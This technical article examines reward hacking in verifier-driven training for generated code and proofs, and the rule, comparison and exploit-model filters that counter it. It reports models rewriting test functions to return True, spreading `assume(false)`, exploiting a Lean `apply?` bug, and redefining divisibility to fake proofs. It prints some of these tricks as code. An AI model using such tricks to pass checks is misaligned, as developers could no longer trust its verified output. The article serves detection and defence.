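# Exploit models and comparison checks against reward hacking in generated code and proofs

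## What a verifier checks and how a wrong program passes it

A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects generated work, such as a computer program, a mathematical proof or a patch to existing software. AI developers use verifiers to train language models. The model makes many attempts at a task, the verifier checks each one, and the model learns from the attempts that pass. Nobody has to grade the work by hand, so the method is cheap to run at scale. But some attempts pass the verifier without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking, and the model learns from these attempts too. The usual defence is to run further checks after the verifier, before anything enters the training data.

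### Specification, implementation and proof

The most familiar verifier is a test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests can show that a bug is present but can rarely show that none remains, because there are too many possible inputs to try. Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program behaves correctly on every input. Dafny and Verus (a tool for Rust programs) use an automated solver for most of the routine logic. Lean, a proof assistant, checks each step of a proof that a person or a model has written.

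A formally verified program has three parts. The specification states what the program must do. The implementation is the code that runs. The proof connects the two. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, write the verifier as a function of all three:

v(specification, implementation, proof) → {0, 1}

The verifier returns 1 if the proof shows that the implementation meets the specification on every permitted input, and 0 otherwise. When it returns 0, it also gives error messages that point to the failing lines.

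Take the task "return the maximum of a list". In Dafny, a correct solution could look like this:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures result in nums
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= result
{
  result := nums[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |nums|
    invariant result in nums
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> nums[j] <= result
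  {
    if nums[i] > result { result := nums[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The first four lines are the specification. The `requires` line sets a precondition on the input, which must be a non-empty list. The `ensures` lines set postconditions on the output, which must come from the list and be at least as large as every element. Without the first postcondition, a program could return a number larger than any in the list, and without the second it could return the first element every time. The loop is the implementation. The `invariant` lines are part of the proof. They state facts that hold on every pass through the loop, and the solver uses these facts to derive the postconditions.

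The verifier cannot check whether the specification matches what the author wants, because the specification is its only record of that. The theorem statement has the same role in mathematics, so a flawless proof of the wrong statement still passes. Writing the statement can be hard. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) cites a project in which expert mathematicians needed a month to translate the statement of one key theorem into Lean, before any proof.

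A test suite is also a specification, but it covers only finitely many inputs. Suppose the tests for `Max` require 7 for [5, 3, 7] and 2 for [1, 2]. A program that returns the last element of the list passes both, even though it would wrongly return 5 for [7, 3, 5], which the tests don't include.

A wrong program can pass the verifier in two ways. Either the specification does not express what the author intended, or the verifier accepts an implementation that does not meet it.

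### The specification misses the intent

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, illustrate the first gap with the same task. Replace the two postconditions of `Max` with a single weaker one, and this program verifies:

```
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The program returns 0 on [5, 3, 7]. The verifier correctly accepts this because 0 is not negative. The same line of the specification would also reject a correct program, because the maximum of [-4, -2] is -2. A specification is weak if some wrong program satisfies it, and a wrong program that passes is an exploit. This exploit is also a degenerate solution, meaning that it does little or none of the task. Preconditions can also make a specification weak. For example, `requires false` permits no input, so every program meets the specification.

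Tan saw almost exactly this case when he trained an open model with reinforcement learning on Dafny versions of programming problems, rewarding it for programs that verified. The formal version of one problem, "Cowbell Packing", required only a non-negative result, and the model wrote `result := 0`. The mean reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581 during training. It is unclear how much of that rise came from weak specifications, because the reward gave partial credit for programs that compiled without verifying, and Tan inspected only five logged problems. In another of the five, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. That program is not an exploit, because it returns the right output, but a model learns very little about writing the algorithm from it.

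Weak specifications are common enough to matter. Bursuc and colleagues had models write verified programs for thousands of specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, then read five random successes for each language and source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original. Vempaty and colleagues ran hidden tests on fully verified programs, and 11.48% of the programs failed on one Rust benchmark (124 of 1,080) and 14.82% on another (229 of 1,545). Some of those failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the tests, so these figures can't be read as rates of weak specifications.

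Sometimes a program has almost no specification. When Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier Dafny pipeline with the model Claude Opus 4.7, the verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked properties such as termination, but it had no general statement about the output to prove.

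### The program assumes what it should prove

The second gap can open under a perfect specification:

```
  ensures result in nums
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= result
{
  assume false;
  result := 0;
}
```

An `assume` statement tells the verifier to take something as true from that point on. Any conclusion follows from a falsehood, so after `assume false` the verifier counts both postconditions as proved, and the program that returns 0 verifies again. Programmers use `assume` to set one part of a proof aside while they debug another. Lean has `sorry` for the same purpose, and Dafny's `{:verify false}` attribute turns off checking for a piece of code.

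A model can also pass a test suite by editing the test files, if it has write access to them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment for studying this. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the function that checks the answer in another. It can solve the puzzle or rewrite the checking function to always return True. Because the puzzle has an exact answer, the paper can define reward hacking precisely, as a case where the reward from the tests is 1 but the true reward, computed from the original puzzle, is 0.

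Each language has a fairly short list of constructs that suspend checking, and a developer can ban them. No such list exists for weak specifications, the first gap, because each specification can be weak in its own way.

### How one accepted trick multiplies

In a self-improving loop, a model samples many attempts, the verifier checks them, and the developer keeps those that pass. The model learns from what was kept before the next round. The accepted programs may become examples in the model's prompt or data for fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights), or the verdict may serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning.

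The selection step favours tricks, because a trick works on hard tasks as well as easy ones. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts use a trick that always passes, and that 10% of its genuine attempts pass. From 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 100 tricks and 990 genuine programs, so tricks make up 9% of the accepted set. If the model then imitates each accepted set in turn, tricks make up 50% of the second set and 91% of the third. The ratio of tricks to genuine programs grows tenfold each round because a trick passes ten times as often. Real models also get better at the genuine task and do not copy their data exactly, so tricks may spread more slowly or not at all.

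A few hacks that pass the checks can spread when a model learns from accepted solutions. AlphaVerus translates Dafny programs into Verus and learns from its own accepted output. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed its filters, it went from one program with `assume(false)` to using it everywhere. Khalifa and colleagues measured the effect on a larger scale. They collected about 16,000 puzzle solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, about 1.2% of which were hacks. They fine-tuned several smaller models on this set and continued with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to hack under reinforcement learning alone, then hacked in 96.3% of its answers. Nearly all of these hacks disabled the checking function. A smaller model that learned to hack without such examples changed the puzzle's target number instead, which suggests that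 the contaminated data taught a specific method as well as a tendency to hack.

Llama 3.1-8B, however, stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning. The introduction to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two rival accounts. In one, reinforcement learning tolerates a verifier's errors and any hacking comes from the base model. In the other, training amplifies hacking. The kind of error may explain part of the disagreement. Random errors reward no particular strategy. But Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, planted realistic bugs in verifiers and found that each bug let through a recognisable family of wrong answers, which a model can learn.

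Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the growth occurs. They divide a model's responses into correct ones (G), accepted but wrong ones (H) and rejected ones (N), and let q be the share of wrong responses among the accepted. For each group, s is the direction in which a change to the model's parameters makes that group more likely. In an idealised, continuous version of training, q rises exactly when

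(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term measures how much learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also favours wrong accepted responses over correct ones. It can be positive or negative. The second term is never negative, and for fixed directions it grows with q, so existing hacks add to the pressure for more hacks. The directions change as the model learns, so the growth can stop or reverse. The result assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response.

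### False acceptance and false rejection

That last assumption rarely holds once a developer adds filters. Together, the filters form a critique stage for candidates, which are attempts that have already passed the verifier. Each filter can reject a correct candidate or accept a wrong one.

| | All checks accept it | Some check rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate does the task | Correct acceptance | False rejection: good data lost |
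| The candidate does not do the task | False acceptance: the model learns from it | Correct rejection |

Ray defines the false-acceptance rate as the fraction of wrong candidates that are accepted, and the false-rejection rate as the fraction of correct candidates that are rejected. Both differ from Moya and colleagues' q, which also depends on the mix of correct and wrong candidates. Suppose a critique stage accepts 10% of wrong candidates and rejects 20% of correct ones. From 150 correct and 50 wrong candidates, it keeps 120 correct and 5 wrong, so 4% of the kept data is wrong. On harder tasks, with 50 correct and 150 wrong candidates, it keeps 40 correct and 15 wrong, so 27% of the kept data is wrong.

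Ray considers false acceptances more dangerous than false rejections for reward hacking, because they let the model collect reward without solving the task. False rejections are still common. According to *Veritas* (2026), 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject a valid solution.

Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, the full training record looks the same whether every accepted response is correct or some are hacks. A developer therefore cannot find the false acceptances by studying the verifier's verdicts more closely, and each filter has to use information from outside the verifier.

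A rule-based filter searches the candidate's text or syntax tree for known tricks. It catches `assume false` with almost no computation, but it misses `ensures result >= 0`, which looks like an ordinary postcondition. A comparison check compares the candidate with a trusted reference, such as the source program, the original theorem statement or the known correct fix. If the reference requires `Max` to return the largest element, the comparison shows that this postcondition is too weak. An exploit model is a second model that ignores the candidate's implementation and tries to satisfy its specification with a simple wrong program. Given the weak specification of `Max`, it can write `result := 0`, and if the verifier accepts that program, the developer discards the candidate. Given the correct specification, it should find no such program, so a candidate that pairs that specification with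 `assume false` would pass this check, and the rule-based filter is still needed to catch it. The exploit model check also assumes that a trivial program cannot be a right answer. That assumption is false for a function that only resets a counter to zero, so the check discards good data.

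## A complete example: the three filters of AlphaVerus

The three-filter design comes from AlphaVerus, which Aggarwal and colleagues released in December 2024 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025. They wanted a language model to write Rust programs verified with Verus, but few such programs existed for it to learn from. More programs existed in Dafny, which had been in use for over a decade, so AlphaVerus translates Dafny programs and reuses the accepted translations as examples.

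Newer systems score far higher, although on other benchmarks. In *Aristotle Learns to Code*, Harmonic claims that its Aristotle system scores 96.8% on VERINA, a test of verifiable code generation from UC Berkeley and Meta. AlphaVerus is still worth studying closely because Aggarwal and colleagues published its prompts, most of its settings and several complete translations, including one that is wrong.

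### One round of translation

The source programs came from DafnyBench, a collection of 782 Dafny programs. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the ones that Dafny could verify without loop invariants or other proof hints, which left 562. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, translated the rest. Its weights stayed the same, so it could improve only through the examples in its prompt. In the first round, the prompt contained a file on Verus syntax and five programs from the Verus repository. In later rounds, the system also added examples picked at random from its accepted translations.

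A round begins with exploration, in which the model writes 256 translations of each Dafny program, under instructions to choose suitable Rust data types and leave the specification unchanged. Verus checks every translation, and those that verify become candidates. Translations that have valid syntax but do not verify go to the repair step.

The repair step, Treefinement, is a tree search. Given a failed program and its error messages, the model writes several repaired versions, each of which it can repair in turn. Aggarwal and colleagues set the tree's breadth to 32 and its maximum depth to 8. A score based on the verifier's output determines which programs the model works on next, so the search can abandon a repair that made things worse and return to a better one. Once a version verifies, it becomes a candidate and the search from that starting program ends.

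During repair, the model may change the specification only to prevent overflow. Whole numbers in Dafny have no upper limit, but an unsigned 32-bit number in Rust can be at most 4,294,967,295, and Verus requires a proof that no calculation exceeds the limit. A good translation may therefore need a precondition that the Dafny program lacks, such as a cap on input size. The repair prompt permits such caps if they are generous, and gives a maximum array length of 10 as an example of one that is too small.

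So a translation can differ from its source and still be right, and the checks have to allow for this. The task also makes reward hacking possible, because the model writes the specification of its own program instead of receiving a fixed one. If it cannot prove the original postcondition, it can get past the verifier by writing an easier one.

Every candidate then goes through the critique stage, and it must pass all three filters. The system stores the results in three pools:

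- **Translations.** Each entry pairs a Dafny program with its accepted Verus version.
- **Repairs.** Each entry holds a failed program, its error messages and the working program that the search eventually reached. The system keeps these only if the final program passed the critique stage.
- **Exploits.** Each entry pairs a specification with a trivial program that satisfied it.

In the next round, the system uses examples from these pools to prompt the translator, the repair step and the exploit model. If the exploit model defeats a translation, the system excludes that translation from the training data but keeps its specification and the exploit as an example, which may help the exploit model find similar gaps.

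### What each filter does

| Filter | Input | Samples per candidate | Rejects the candidate when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Text of the programs | None | A known trick appears |
| Comparison model | Dafny program and Verus program | 32 | At least r samples object |
| Exploit model | Verus specification only | 32 | Any sample verifies |

The rules search for the string `assume(false)`, for `#[verifier::external]`, which tells Verus to ignore the item it is attached to, and for trivial preconditions.

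The comparison model checks whether the two programs have the same preconditions and postconditions. Aggarwal and colleagues have it write out each program's conditions, compare them step by step and finish with Yes or No. The prompt lists differences to ignore, including a reworded implication and an extra limit on input size that prevents overflow. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the prompt treats a limit of n ≤ 47 as reasonable and n ≤ 5 as wrong. The 47th Fibonacci number, 2,971,215,073, is the largest that fits in an unsigned 32-bit integer. A limit of n ≤ 5 would guarantee correct results for only a handful of inputs.

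The system asks the model this question 32 times with random sampling and rejects the candidate if at least r answers are No. The settings in the preprint specify the 32 samples but not r. A lower r catches more bad translations but also discards more good ones.

The exploit model receives the Verus specification, but not the Dafny program or the body of the translation. Its prompt describes a trivial solution as one that usually has one to five lines, uses no complex data structures and tends to return a constant. The model writes 32 such programs, and Verus checks them. If any of them verifies, the system discards the translation.

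The prompt includes a worked example, a function that should compute 2 to the power n. Its specification, with a trivial body added here to complete it, amounts to this:

```
fn compute_power(n: u32) -> (result: u32)
    requires n >= 0, n <= 10000
    ensures result == result
{
    0
}
```

Every number equals itself, so the postcondition holds whatever the function returns. The program above returns 0, which is not a power of 2, but still satisfies the specification. The first precondition is also always true, because an unsigned number can't be negative.

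The example also suggests why a translator might end up with such a postcondition. The function returns a 32-bit number, but n can be as large as 10,000. When n is 32 or more, 2^n doesn't fit in the return type, so no program could meet the proper postcondition on every permitted input. A careful translator would lower the limit on n to 31. Writing `result == result` also removes the errors about the postcondition, because it leaves nothing about 2^n to prove.

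This check works only if the exploit model's programs contain no banned constructs. If the model could use `assume(false)`, the system would discard every translation, even the good ones.

The comparison and exploit models can each catch bad translations that the other misses. If the Dafny source has a weak postcondition and the translation copies it faithfully, the comparison model should answer Yes because the two specifications match. The exploit model can still reject the translation, because it looks for a trivial solution regardless of where the specification came from. If the translation's specification is precise but describes a different task, only the comparison model has the information to reject it.

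### What AlphaVerus kept

AlphaVerus translated about 45% of the 562 Dafny programs. The final collection held 247 translated programs, 102 repair histories and 579 exploit pairs. Exploits can outnumber translations because one Dafny program may produce many candidates over several rounds, and each candidate's specification can have its own exploits. Calculating a rejection rate would also require the number of candidates that entered the critique stage.

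The 45% counts translations that Verus verified and the critique models judged to match their sources, so it relies on the filters' own verdicts. In the December 2024 version, Aggarwal and colleagues do not report a sample of translations that people labelled as right or wrong. Without one, nobody can calculate any filter's false-acceptance or false-rejection rate. They did report a manual analysis for a different check, which looked for overlap between their collection and the test benchmarks. GPT-4 compared each pair of programs four times, the system flagged a pair if more than two answers found them similar, and the manual analysis agreed well with the result.

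The collection did help models write verified code. In one test, models received the specifications of 85 functions from a Verus version of HumanEval and had to write both the code and the proof for each. A function counted as solved if any attempt verified. With a few ordinary examples in its prompt, Llama 3.1 70B solved 11.8%. With examples from the collection it solved 27.1%, and with tree search as well it solved 32.9%. The examples also helped models that weren't used to make them. GPT-4o, for example, went from 27.1% to 37.7%.

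These gains are evidence that the collection contains useful programs, but only weak evidence that the filters help, because Aggarwal and colleagues did not repeat the test with an unfiltered collection. The score also depends on whether the verifier accepts a program, so it counts any wrong program that a benchmark's specification permits.

One of the printed solutions comes close to this. The task is to find the largest prime factor of a number n. The generated program starts with 1 as its answer and tries only the numbers below n, so it returns 1 for a prime such as 7. Verus accepts the program because the benchmark's formal definition of a prime also holds for 1, and because the postcondition compares the answer only with prime factors smaller than n. The original HumanEval task includes the assumption that n is not prime, so the program is a fair answer to that task. The formal version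 omits this assumption and requires only that n be at least 2. Anyone who relied on the function's name and its verified specification would get a wrong answer for every prime.

### Self-improvement without the filters

To test whether the critique stage mattered, Aggarwal and colleagues switched it off and ran the self-improvement loop on 100 programs from DafnyBench. This was the run in which `assume(false)` spread from one program to all of them. Verified translations rose to a large fraction of the 100, mainly because of that trick, while the number of correct translations levelled off.

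The weights were not trained, so the trick must have spread through the examples in the prompt. This can happen quickly. Suppose the pool holds 20 translations, one of them using the trick, and each prompt contains five examples drawn at random. A quarter of the prompts will include the trick. If five more translations with the trick then enter the pool, six of the 25 will use it, and 78% of prompts will include at least one of those six.

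Heavy sampling makes this worse, because the model attempts each program 256 times and a single attempt that verifies is enough for the program to count as translated. If an example in the prompt leads the model to use the trick in 1% of its attempts, there is a 92% chance that it uses the trick at least once in 256 attempts.

Aggarwal and colleagues report that after `assume(false)` was banned, the model moved on to trivial specifications, translations with small gaps in the specification, and less common debugging statements, including one that permits infinite loops. A postcondition applies only when a function returns, so a function that runs forever satisfies every postcondition. Verus normally prevents this by requiring a proof that a loop ends, but a program that turns off this requirement can loop forever and still pass verification.

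The rules must catch the infinite loop, just as they must catch `assume(false)`. The exploit model never receives it, and the comparison model has no basis for rejecting it if the specification copies the source exactly.

The experiment supports having a critique stage, but it can't show how much each filter contributes, because Aggarwal and colleagues removed all three together. The most dramatic result was the spread of `assume(false)`, which a search for that string would have stopped. The case for the two models rests on the tricks that appeared after the ban, but Aggarwal and colleagues give only examples of these and don't report how often each occurred or which filter caught it. A run with only the rules, and another with the rules and one of the models, would have separated the effects.

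In AlphaVerus, a developer who finds a bad translation can delete it from the pool, and it will not appear in later prompts. Deletion helps less in systems that train a model's weights on verified programs, because the developer would have to train again to remove what the model learned from a false acceptance. *ATLAS* generates 2,700 verified Dafny programs, breaks them into 19,000 training examples and uses them to raise a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 32.4% to 56.9% on DafnyBench. *Propose, Solve, Verify* trains a model through self-play, in which the system also generates new problems, and finds that performance grows with the number of problems and rounds.

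### A wrong translation among the printed examples

Aggarwal and colleagues print three translations in full to show what AlphaVerus can do. The shortest starts from a Dafny function R, defined step by step:

- R(0) = 0
- R(n) = R(n − 1) − n, if R(n − 1) is greater than n
- R(n) = R(n − 1) + n, otherwise

The Dafny program computes R(n) with a loop, and its postcondition requires the result to equal R(n). The Verus translation has a different postcondition:

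```
ensures r == n * (n + 1) / 2
```

This is the formula for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. It would be right if the function always added, but R sometimes subtracts.

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(n), required by the Dafny program | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| n(n + 1)/2, required by the Verus program | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 |

R(n) and the formula agree up to n = 3. At n = 4, the previous value, 6, is greater than 4, so R subtracts 4 and gives 2, while the formula adds 4 and gives 10. Every later value of R includes this subtraction, so R(n) is lower than the formula by at least 8 for every n from 4 upwards.

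The body of the translation has the same error. It keeps a loop from the Dafny program, but the loop only counts up to n and has no effect on the result. The program then evaluates the formula and returns its value. The code does what its specification requires, so Verus correctly accepts it. The program contains none of the strings that the rules ban, and its preconditions are the kind of size limits that the prompts allow.

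The exploit model can't detect this error either, because the specification permits exactly one output for each input. When n is 4, for example, a program must return 10 to verify. Any program that verifies therefore returns the same numbers as the translation. The specification is wrong only because it doesn't match the Dafny program, which the exploit model doesn't receive.

It could still have rejected the translation by luck. The system rejects a translation when any short solution verifies, and the formula fits on one line. But the plain formula probably fails to verify because of overflow. The precondition allows n up to 99,999, so multiplying n by n + 1 can give almost 10 billion. That is too large for a 32-bit machine, which Verus has to consider by default. The printed translation avoids the problem by doing the multiplication with 128-bit numbers. If the exploit model had written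 and proved that version, the system would have discarded the translation because the solution was short. The same rule would discard a correct program of the same length.

The comparison model had enough information to notice the difference, because it received both programs, one with the postcondition `r == R(n)` and the other with the formula. But it had to look up the definition of R and either account for the subtraction or calculate as far as n = 4, since the results match for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The prompt may also have made the mistake more likely. It mentions helper functions such as R, but it ends with a reminder to focus on the preconditions and postconditions of the main function, and the subtraction appears only in the helper.

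If this translation went through the same critique as the rest of the collection, fewer than r of the 32 samples flagged it. These samples were not independent, because AlphaVerus uses a single model. The model that misread R as a simple sum also judged whether the translation was faithful. A misreading the model tends to make is likely to recur across its samples, and taking more of them would not remove it.

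The other two printed translations appear faithful, though a text comparison would reject both. One is a pair of functions that search a list for the last occurrence of a value. The Verus version keeps the postconditions and adds two limits on the input. The first ensures that the position fits the 32-bit return type. The second restricts the search to fewer than 100,000 elements, which narrows the guarantee more than is needed to prevent overflow. The other translation is a proof about two versions of a counter. The Verus program renames most of the definitions and reorganises the rest.

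One error in three examples doesn't give an error rate for the 247 programs, because Aggarwal and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate complex translations. But the loop could repeat this kind of error. If the pair is in the pool, later prompts may present it as an example of a good translation, even though it replaces a definition that is awkward to prove with a formula that is easy to prove. Running both programs on the inputs 0 to 4 and comparing their outputs would have been enough to reject the pair.

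## Writing rules that reject known tricks

Rules would not have caught the faulty translation of R, but they take little compute, need no second model and give the same answer every time, so it makes sense to run them before any slower check.

In order of increasing depth, a rule can search a candidate's source text, parse the text into a syntax tree, or use the proof checker to find what the finished proof relies on. The proof assistant Lean illustrates the differences between these checks because models have found tricks that pass each one.

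### Three depths of rule

A string rule searches the source for banned words. For example, AlphaVerus searches for `assume(false)`, and a common Lean rule searches for `sorry`. Such a rule can take a single line of code, but it checks only spelling. In Verus, `assume(1 == 2)` has the same effect as `assume(false)`, but a search for `assume(false)` misses it. A string rule can also reject a correct proof, as when a simple search for `sorry` discards a Lean proof because it contains the comment "sorry for the long case split".

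A syntax-tree rule parses the program into a nested structure with labelled parts, such as a theorem, its statement, its proof and any comments. The rule can then ban every `assume` outside comments, whatever its argument or spacing. It can also check that the candidate states the same theorem as the original problem, under the same definitions. But the tree contains only what the author wrote. Much of a Lean proof consists of tactics, which are commands that tell Lean how to carry out a step, and the tree doesn't show whether a tactic leaves a gap when it runs.

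A dependency rule applies to the finished proof. Lean expands the source into a fully detailed proof, which a small core program called the kernel checks. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms (statements accepted without proof) that a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. When an author writes `sorry` in place of a proof, Lean fills the gap with another axiom, `sorryAx`, which can stand in for a proof of anything. The command then lists `sorryAx` for every theorem that depends on the gap, even if the gap is in a lemma several steps away.

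### The `apply?` bug

Lean's `apply?` tactic searches the library for a result that might help with the current goal. It is meant for drafting, and a proof that still depends on an unfinished `apply?` step should produce a warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains how older versions of Lean could lose that warning. The tactic inserted a hidden `sorry` without reporting an error. If the proof also caused an error in Lean's universe levels, which prevent types from containing themselves, Lean stopped before it added the theorem to its record of proved results, the step that would have produced the warning. Lean then reported success for a theorem that the kernel had not checked.

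The bug affected at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model. One was for miniF2F, a set of olympiad-level problems, and two were for PutnamBench, which formalises problems from an undergraduate competition. In one of the PutnamBench proofs, the model had to show that a product of two whole numbers, a × b, is at most n. It rewrote the product as a cardinal number, which measures the size of a set, including infinite sets. It then called `apply?` for the inequality itself, which was the only hard part. Rewriting the product didn't help prove the inequality, but it triggered the universe error. Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0.

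A later audit shows how much a word search can miss. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested a tree-search method with three proving models on four benchmarks, using Lean 4.15.0. Their server compiled each proof and scanned it for the word `sorry`. They then added `#print axioms` to every proof that passed and compiled it again. For one Putnam problem, Lean returned this:

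```
'putnam_1997_b5' depends on axioms:
  [propext, sorryAx, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

The word `sorry` does not appear in the source. The proof is by induction, and its main step tries several automatic tactics before falling back on `apply?`. When Vamshi and Yang removed the fallback, the proof no longer compiled.

All the false successes came from the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on PutnamBench, which has 659 problems. The table shows how many problems the model appeared to solve, with and without tree search.

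| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With independent attempts, quadrupling the number of samples seemed to add five solutions, but the audited total rose by only one. These numbers are small and come from single runs, but they fit the pattern in AlphaVerus, where heavy sampling gave a trick more chances to succeed. The audit found no such proofs from the other two models, and none from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on the other three benchmarks.

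The two accounts of the bug are not fully consistent. If Lean had dropped the theorem, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe, `#print axioms` would have had no theorem to report on. But the audited proofs existed as theorems, with `sorryAx` among their axioms, so they may have failed in a related way. Vamshi and Yang, who say they are not Lean experts, linked these proofs to the bug through patterns that DeepSeek had reported.

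A script that only searches Lean's output for `sorryAx` could accept a theorem that Lean never recorded. The same could happen if the file contains `#exit`, which makes Lean stop reading before it reaches a later `#print axioms` line. A safer rule requires an axiom listing for the right theorem and checks that every axiom in it is on an approved list.

Vamshi and Yang used the string `apply?` only to pick out suspicious proofs and relied on the axiom listing for the verdict. Banning the string would be simpler, but it could discard good proofs. Models often write chains of fallback tactics, and if an earlier tactic finishes the goal, a later `apply?` never runs.

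The files that state the problems need checking too. Benchmark authors often write `sorry` where the proof should go, and Lean then lets other proofs cite the unproved statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which states a theorem without letting other proofs cite it. They also warn against writing problems as axioms, since a model can "prove" such a problem by citing the axiom. Their checker reported 199 cases of unsound axioms in ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems.

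### Nine ways to cheat in Lean

An axiom listing shows what a proof assumes, but a model can also cheat by changing the problem. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat team, March 2026) describes an open model with 560 billion parameters that writes Lean proofs. During reinforcement learning, the model's pass rate on the training problems jumped around step 80. The reward at that point required the proof to compile and the target theorem to match the original. The model could still edit everything around the theorem, because useful proofs often need extra definitions and helper lemmas.

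One of the team's examples uses a Putnam problem from 2025. Let S be a non-empty set of positive whole numbers such that, whenever n is in S, every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ is also in S. The task is to show that S contains every positive whole number. A cheating proof can put this line above the theorem:

```
local instance : Dvd ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
```

It redefines divisibility so that every whole number divides every other. S then contains every positive whole number almost immediately. The text of the theorem hasn't changed, so a check on the theorem alone accepts it. Listing the axioms the proof uses doesn't reveal the trick either, because the proof is valid under the new meaning of "divides" and needs no unusual axiom.

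The LongCat team studied proofs from the model that had learned to cheat and sorted the tricks into nine patterns, grouped here by what they change:

| What changes | Patterns |
|---|---|
| The theorem | A trivial theorem replaces the original under the same name |
| How much Lean reads | `#exit` hides the rest of the file |
| What the proof may assume | A new axiom; a global variable that carries a contradictory premise |
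| How Lean reads or checks the code | New macros or notation; `unsafe` or `partial` definitions that avoid safety checks |
| What the theorem's terms mean | A redefined background concept; a false local instance, as in the example; an altered definition that the problem relies on |

To catch these tricks, the team wrote a small parser that converts the problem and the proof into syntax trees and compares the two strictly. A proof must compile and pass this check before it becomes training data. They also added the check to the reward and restarted reinforcement learning from step 80.

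The team then compared two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems. One had continued to step 100 with the old reward, and the other had reached step 96 with the repaired reward. Each row of the table adds a check to those above it.

| Checks applied | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| The proof compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The target theorem also matches | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
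| The syntax-tree check also passes | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Under the old reward, the model appeared to solve nearly everything, but the syntax-tree check rejected 713 of its 999 apparent successes, or 71%. The check on the target theorem removed only four proofs. The old reward already included that check, so the model had an incentive to change the theorem's surroundings rather than the theorem itself.

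The repaired reward produced fewer proofs that compiled but many more that passed every check. Some cheating remained, since the syntax-tree check rejected 203 of the 702 proofs (29%) that passed the other two checks, leaving 499. That count is only as reliable as the syntax-tree check, which also supplied the reward. A proof using a tenth kind of trick that the check missed would count as a success, and a correct proof with an unusual but harmless definition could count as a failure, but the totals alone wouldn't show either error.

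### A gate for Dafny postconditions

Rules can also require something to be present. In Dafny, a program can verify without any postcondition, so Vempaty and colleagues built a rule, the ensures-binding gate, that checks for one. It applies to systems that keep the specification and the program in separate files. The specification file defines predicates (functions that return true or false) such as `IsMax(nums, result)`, and the program's postconditions are supposed to refer to them.

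Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the postconditions of a method, Ids(Eᵢ) the set of names that appear in Eᵢ, and Preds(S) the set of predicates and functions that the specification S defines. The gate accepts the method exactly when

n ≥ 1 and, for some i and some p ∈ Preds(S), p ∈ Ids(Eᵢ)

The method must have at least one postcondition that names a predicate or function from the specification. Any other postconditions may state extra facts in any form. The gate checks this rule on the syntax tree in under 10 milliseconds per component, without running the solver.

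Vempaty and colleagues applied the gate to their reproduction of the earlier Dafny pipeline. On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 samples, but only 1.9% of the accepted samples passed. Most of the rest had no postcondition, and 3.4% had postconditions that named nothing from the specification. On two other benchmarks, 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted samples passed.

The pipeline's prompt probably explains much of this. Its example shows a method without a postcondition, followed by a list of expected results for particular inputs. Dafny assumes these expectations during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The model copied this pattern, so the low pass rate is weak evidence of whether it could write proper postconditions.

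Of the 1,640 samples, 1,519 passed HumanEval's basic tests, but only about 31 passed the gate. The gate therefore rejected nearly 1,500 programs that had passed the tests, so its 98% rejection rate doesn't mean that 98% of the programs were wrong. Most of these look like false rejections if the aim is to collect working code, but they are poor examples for teaching a model to write verified code, because their proofs establish almost nothing about the output.

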